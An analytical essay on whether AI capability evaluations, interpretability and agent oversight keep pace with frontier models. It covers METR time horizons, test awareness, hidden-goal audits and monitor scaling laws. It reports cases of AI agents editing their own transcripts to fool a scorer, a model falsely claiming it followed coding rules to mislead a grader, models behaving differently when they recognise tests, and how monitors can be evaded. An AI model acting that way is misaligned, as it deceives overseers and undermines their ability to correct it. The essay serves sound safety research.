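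Verification is harder between governments. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to legally restrict the sharing of such research and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan already makes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the secret research and could use it to run the forbidden systems covertly. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very bad, but valued the restrictions mainly for the delay they would bring.

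Holding capability at a limit would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that progress would still seem fast at the pace he wants. This argument is easier to accept for a delay of months than for the ten years in *AI 2040*. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, about 7 percent of the people alive at the start would die in those ten years, though superintelligence might not have saved all of them.

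If Carlsmith's break-even point for one year of delay scales in proportion to the length of the delay, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by between 1 and 10 percentage points to break even. A limit tied to a milestone can end early if the safety work goes well, and a shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to break even. But if the work fails, the limit could last indefinitely, and the pressure to declare the milestone met will grow every year.

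## Tests of dangerous capabilities and whether they keep up

A limit on capability or a threshold in a company policy works only if someone notices when a model reaches it. Most orderings therefore put evaluations first. A developer that plans to add a safeguard once a model can help build a weapon needs a working test for that ability before it needs the safeguard.

A developer can avoid relying on the test by applying the safeguard to every model, or by treating a model as dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. This is reasonable for safeguards that add little expense or delay, but a developer will rarely accept a long halt in development just because its tests are too weak to show whether a model is dangerous.

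Ability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and they become less informative once models pass nearly all of them. Disposition tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Their results can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50 percent time horizon, the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own. A model's horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

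METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its basic form the curve is:

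P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and α sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which that probability is one half, because the exponent is zero when t = h.

A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can run, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

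The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than newcomers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### How the tasks ran out

In early 2026, models reached the limit of what METR's task collection can measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

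METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that same month. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks as unreliable.

The intervals are wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point to locate it well. When a model passes almost every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but has little evidence of how long. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so METR could not conclude from these results alone that Mythos Preview was the stronger model.

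The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the collection that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculates the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. If the times are wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in all of these variations, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

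The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50 percent horizons. Better results can even lower a model's score. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes in the data reduces its estimated horizon by about 25 percent. Those failures had flattened the curve, so without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

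### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published new capability results for public models on November 20, 2026. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

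Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement matters for automated AI research, where someone has to choose which question to work on and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Developers also find it harder to train models on such work, because reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer.

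METR is also trying a method that doesn't require tasks too hard for a model to finish. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The test has no fixed point at which a model passes, because participants can keep improving the script. But this was a pilot on one task, and comparing two models doesn't show whether either is dangerous.

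### Why capability has no scale with equal units

Another way to get past the limits of one test is to combine many. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

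The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is two units above the benchmark and a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch fits all the scores together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests and add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

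Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that these units need not be equal amounts of capability. He explains that a claim about the size of an improvement needs a scale like Celsius, where one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50 percent better.

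The distances between models' scores on the ECI depend on the curve the index assumes. In Epoch's own comparison, a clipped straight line fit the benchmark data about as well as the S-shaped curve the index uses. The index also assumes that the curve differs between benchmarks only in steepness and position. Without that assumption, the data support a ranking of models but not the distances between them.

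Lewis thinks the choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem than the choice of curve. People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. In 2024, as companies introduced reasoning models, researchers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration the ECI shows in 2024 may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the models may simply have improved faster.

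Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but each extra hour doesn't represent the same gain in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that update would be a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points in the raw share of METR's tasks completed. On that scale, the same update is a gain of only about eight points.

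In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What an index can still tell people

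A composite index is still defensible despite much of this criticism. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single ranking reflects real differences between models. Lewis accepts that the ranking mostly works and that another reasonable curve would not change the broad picture much. The ECI also agrees fairly well with the logarithm of METR's horizons, even though the two come from different tasks.

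Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis replies that the agreement may be less independent than it looks, because METR's collection also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

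However, a high rank on the ECI doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two ranked highest.

Using the index to replace missing measurements is riskier still. Some people estimate the time horizons of newer models from their ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares such estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies, all at 80 percent success. For matched models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolated estimate is 26.7 hours, while the company figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and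 9 minutes at Google.

METR's measurements could be correct despite the gap. Its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and it has long warned that models do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But if a policy set its threshold at a one-day horizon, one figure would be above it and the other below.

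Lewis's argument weakens claims about speed the most. Suppose a model's horizon goes from one hour to two in one year and from two to four in the next. Progress was steady if counted in doublings, but twice as fast in the second year if counted in hours. The same problem affects the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models now gain ECI points about twice as fast as before. This is good evidence that something changed, but another scale that ranks the models in the same order could give a different multiple.

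A claim that a safety tool is "two years behind" can be sound if it refers to the calendar. If people first used systems with some ability in 2026 and the matching tool passed its test in 2028, the tool was two years late on any scale that ranks the models correctly. That doesn't mean the tool needs another two years to catch up, which would be a forecast about rates of progress. The two-year figure also doesn't measure how dangerous the gap is, since models may change very little in one two-year period and a great deal in the next.

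For this reason, the ahead-or-behind rule needs only an order and two dates. Lewis advises arguing about specific questions in their own terms, for example by counting incidents and newly found software flaws to judge whether AI is a serious cyber risk. Narrow thresholds like those in company policies fit this advice better than a limit on general capability.

### Testing time and release time

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR first has to choose software that brings out the model's abilities. Afterwards, people check whether the model cheated in any runs, and broken tasks or equipment often force restarts. The whole process is still short compared with the time between major models. Testing falls behind when harder tasks take too long to build or when people use models before outsiders can test them.

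| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2026 | METR introduces its enlarged set of tasks |
| February 5 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 20 | METR publishes a horizon for Opus 4.6 |
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| March | METR tests Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| May 8 | METR publishes the result and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
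| November 20 | METR publishes results that include much longer tasks |

METR took only 15 days to publish a result for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the public result came a month after the model was announced and 73 days after internal use began. Five weeks after METR introduced its January tasks, Cotra was already calling them nearly saturated, and results with much longer tasks did not come out until November. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon.

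As models improve, testing them will require harder tasks, which will probably take longer to build. Timing one person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and METR needs several people for a reliable average. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports for METR's original plot, they would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months. METR can save time by estimating task lengths, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but this makes the results less certain. The laboratory trial of AI help with biology was also too slow to keep up with the models.

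Test builders can respond by starting new tests before the current tasks saturate and designing them for models several generations ahead. But every current model may then fail completely, which makes it hard to tell how close the next model is to passing. A useful set of tests needs some tasks that current models can nearly do and others far beyond them.

### Models that recognise a test

Longer tasks don't improve a test of disposition if the model can tell that the situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The score was the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83,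 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models spotted tests of agents more accurately than tests in ordinary chats.

The researchers asked the question directly, so this experiment doesn't show that models consider it unprompted or behave differently as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, provides evidence about behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or underperforming on purpose. The model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 tests unlike those in its training.

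The researchers could not rule out that part of this large fall in covert actions came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that lack of awareness made them more common.

A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on the results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in a situation it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the developer measures a rate of 1 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 96 percent, the measured rate falls fivefold to 0.2 percent, even though the successor is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

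Training a model on demonstrations, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, partly solves this problem for tests of ability. It doesn't help with tests of whether a model would choose to misbehave, because training it to misbehave would not reveal what it would have chosen. Developers can make those tests more realistic instead, but the next model may recognize a test that today's model does not. They can also monitor models doing real work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but by then the model is already in use.

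### Which tests are ahead

METR's tests of long software tasks stayed ahead of AI models until early 2026. They could place Opus 4.5 at about five hours, well within the range of the tasks. Opus 4.6 is a borderline case, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests were behind by February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, which METR could then measure only as "at least 16 hours". The tasks added in November came too late to change that, and they will be ahead of the next generation only if they can still distinguish between its models.

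So far, tests of research judgement are ahead of the capability they measure. METR had people scoring AI-designed evaluations before any model it tested could produce a useful design. This lead may be fragile, because finding no useful designs gives little warning of when the first will come, and the scoring depends on a few experts.

Tests of disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave, have not kept up with model capabilities. By 2025, models could recognise many tests and behaved differently when they did, but no one had shown that such tests give accurate results for models that recognise them. A model that misbehaves in a test may well misbehave elsewhere, so the tests can still reveal problems, but a good result can't by itself support the argument that a capable model is trustworthy.

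## Experiments on reading a model's plans from its internal activity

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but hiding what it is computing may be harder. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called "activations", which partly record what it is working towards. If researchers could read a plan in them, they would have evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves during tests. Clymer and colleagues expected arguments from trustworthiness to need this kind of evidence.

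### What would count as ready

The tool has to work before models can carry out a plan over a long task while misleading people about their aims. It would be ready if it could detect a plan that a current frontier model never states, with known error rates, before anyone starts using that model.

False alarms matter as much as misses. If one run in 10,000 contains a hidden plan, a monitor that catches 80 percent of hidden plans and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs would send reviewers about 125 false alarms for every real plan it caught.

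An early form of the capability was in use by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) draws on METR's investigation, which found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work because they believed a scorer would read them. They had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

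The changes were small, and investigators still got most of their evidence from the transcripts, so the concealment was far from reliable. But Henry points out that, as far as the published reports show, nobody read the main model's internal activity during the break-in. OpenAI told METR that the model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so nobody could read it afterwards either.

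### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

Some of the clearest evidence that models plan internally comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They approximated it with a second model built from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a concept a person can name, and traced how the features influenced one another.

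Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so it had been writing towards a word it had already chosen. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

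Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and couldn't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method had missed it. Across all kinds of prompts, they got satisfying insight from about a quarter. That is good enough for discovering how models work, but a safety check has to distinguish the absence of a plan from a failure to detect one.

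A tool can also find a plan that the model isn't using. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations of three families of open models, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on them.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter standard. A model counts as planning only if the same internal representation causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it, as when a plan to write "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". Some models met this standard in simple cases, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

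The poetry experiments don't show that anyone could piece together an agent's plan from its activations. A rhyme is only a few words away, and the model has no reason to conceal it. An agent's plan might unfold over thousands of steps and exist partly in notes the agent writes for itself.

### Finding a goal that researchers planted

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested concealment more directly by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret goal. Developers often train chatbots with a "reward model", a separate model that scores their answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained the chatbot on these documents, then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. Investigators had to find the single motive behind its odd habits.

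Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes an exercise of this kind in which several teams looked for a planted flaw. More than one team found it, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. This shows that access to a model's internals can help, but not that the successful teams needed it.

In later experiments with AI agents as investigators, the agents succeeded when their interpretability tool had been trained on the same fictional documents as the model, and failed when it hadn't. The tool may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents. Someone auditing a real model won't know which documents matter, and there may be no such documents.

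People who knew what to look for could nevertheless see the goal inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the fictional study that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same questions without the chat format. One of the model's odd habits was adding a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the related features cut the chance of this from about 48 to 12 percent.

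### Translating internal activity into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't require researchers to know what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train the first copy to describe an activation in words and the second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error between the original and the rebuilt version:

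loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the text from the first copy, and R turns that text back into an activation. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. In the versions the researchers evaluated, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

Nothing in this formula rewards a description for being true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second copy still rebuilt the activations almost as well, which suggests it was using the ordinary meaning of the words.

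Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. The descriptions again pointed to "rabbit" at the line break. The researchers edited them to refer to a mouse, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Anthropic also used the method in its pre-release assessments of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In several cases, researchers had already noticed a problem and used the descriptions to look for its cause. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated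 answers.

The example closest to a hidden plan came from Mythos Preview's training. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, though nothing in its written output mentioned this. A careful reader of the code could have caught the false statement, but not the reason for it.

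The method most often found something missing from the model's words when it was used to look for test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They used it to describe the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of the evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts met this standard. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

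Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model recognised it was being tested at a rate of 16 percent on a test for destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark, and below 1 percent in real conversations. The rate fell when researchers made the tests more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. These results are good evidence that a developer can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. They don't measure how often the method finds hidden plans, because recognising a test is not a plan.

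### How much the translations miss

The method also missed test awareness that the model had put in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated test awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. One reason is that the method sampled only 50 points from a response thousands of tokens long. The problem would be worse for a long-running agent. If signs of a plan appeared at 200 of an agent's 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would have less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

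Applying the method to every token takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. In May, Anthropic considered this impractical for whole transcripts of long tasks.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. Researchers can check claims about the text the model was reading, but they have no known correct answer against which to check claims about what the model intended. They trust broad themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby points, and look for confirmation from other methods. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong.

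Because the goal was planted, researchers can check whether an investigator has found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI investigator examine the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, without access to the training data. With the new method, the investigator found the planted goal in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts. Without the method, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

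This is an advance because the investigator no longer needed the incriminating documents, but it still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Repeated attempts might help. If each had an independent 13 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would find the motive at least once about 94 percent of the time. But the developer would then have to choose among 20 reports, and would need to know how often the investigator reports a hidden motive in a model that has none.

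Models process text in a series of layers, and the result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. A version of the method trained on a later layer detected individual habits but not the motive behind them. Earlier research had shown which layer to use in this case, but nobody would have that guidance for an unfamiliar model.

### From full explanation to tools that work now

In 2025, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He strongly expected the field to have a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

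He feared this would be too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Five years from his essay is 2030, three years after the later date. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but even the full two years would be shorter than the three-year gap.

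Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from trying to fully explain how neural networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

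Lindsey also gives two reasons the work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who read only its text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models misbehaved, which often depends on knowing what the model was computing when it acted. With 2027 less than a month away, the 2025 goal looks very unlikely to be met on time, though Amodei's longer bet could still succeed.

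Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Henry quotes their judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments.

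Other groups use probes, which are narrower tools: small classifiers that detect a particular pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes that detect when a model is gaming its score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, below AI reviewers, investigating agents and human responders. Probes use little enough compute to run in real time, but one trained to detect cheating may not detect a plan that nobody anticipated.

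This limitation is the best argument for still trying to explain models fully. A narrow tool can detect a particular problem, but only a tool that covers most of what a model computes could give strong evidence that it has no dangerous plan. Amodei wanted a general scan for this reason, and because a deceptive model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive.

Current methods are far from that coverage. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The pragmatic groups can reply that a complete explanation is useless if it arrives after the models it was meant to check. They are probably right for the next few years, but their tools will only support a claim that a developer looked for certain problems, which doesn't establish that a model has no hidden aims.

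### Behind, and what would change that

Interpretability of planning is behind under the ahead-or-behind rule. By July 2026 OpenAI was running agents that pursued a goal over a long task and falsified parts of their own record, and no tool had passed a test of detecting such plans on a frontier model. Arguably the agents concealed too little to show the full capability, in which case researchers still have some time. But the best result on a planted goal comes from a small, older model and a method that usually failed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

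A convincing test would use several versions of a current frontier model, some trained to pursue different hidden goals over tasks lasting many hours and others with no hidden goal. Auditors would receive no training data and no hint about which versions had hidden goals, and they would have to finish before staff began using the model. They would then report how many of the goals they found, how often they flagged a version that had none, and how well a second team did using only behavioural tests.

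Anthropic has tried an easier version, and reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. If the tool caught covert saboteurs at error rates set in advance, it would be ready before later models that are better at concealment. It would still come too late for the agents already in use. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

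## Oversight of long-running agents, in tests and in use

Developers can't yet rule out a harmful plan by looking inside a model, so they also have to watch what it does. To oversee an agent, someone or something must notice a harmful action in time to stop it. Longer tasks make this harder because the agent does more than people can review.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their work week to read everything those agents wrote.

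Asking a person to approve each of an agent's actions does not provide adequate oversight. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from the software company Unless, reports Anthropic's figures for its programming agent, Claude Code, including results from a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests. Human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent.

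The automated check did much better, but its misses add up over a long task. If an agent issued ten dangerous commands and the check had an independent 89 percent chance of catching each one, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one got through. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, since a check that misses one kind of command will probably miss it again.

A check of this kind can block a command before it runs, but a monitor that reads the record afterwards helps only if someone acts on its warning quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, in the context of law, that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them, and that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. Good oversight therefore depends on how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers, what share of harmful actions it detects, and how soon the agent stops.

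### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The share a monitor detects depends partly on how capable it is compared with the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between language models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. The researchers gave every model two ratings for each game, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H), using the Elo system from chess:

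P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. There, a 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

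| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains from greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Mainly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
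| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

These success rates are for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers used the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success. The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger.

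Adding steps helps only if catching is easier than evading for models of equal ability. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. If equally capable Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched, a Guard 400 points less capable than its Houdini wins 9 percent of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If a Guard is rated 400 points above an equally capable Houdini, one step across the same capability gap succeeds 50 percent of the time and two steps succeed 58 percent of the time, but a third step lowers the chance.

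Under the same formula, a Guard must be rated about 511 points above its opponent in the game itself to win 95 percent of the time, and about 798 points above to win 99 percent of the time. The Guard doesn't have to be the more capable model in general, because a developer can design the task to favour it, for example by letting it see information that the agent can't hide. But a Guard that was good enough for the last agent may not be good enough for a stronger one, so the developer needs to have that advantage in place before putting the stronger agent to work.

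The games are much simpler than real oversight. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and stronger models did better at that game because more of their faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. Playing an escaping AI in a story also differs from escaping. Engels and colleagues warn that Debate could fail if advanced agents worked together to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a real monitor would fail. They are better evidence that success depends heavily on the task, and that there is no general rule for how much weaker an overseer can safely be than the system it oversees.

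### Reading what agents write to themselves

Reading an agent's chain of thought gives a weaker overseer the kind of advantage it needs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They worried, as Schulz did in his dependency tree, that later training or a new model design could make the chain of thought less informative.

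Training could unintentionally teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Suppose a model took 100 shortcuts both before and after the penalty, but its reasoning mentioned 90 of them before and only 40 after. To someone who read only the reasoning, the problem would appear to shrink by more than half, when in fact they would be missing 60 shortcuts instead of 10. Developers therefore have to protect the reasoning during training, before they need the monitor that reads it.

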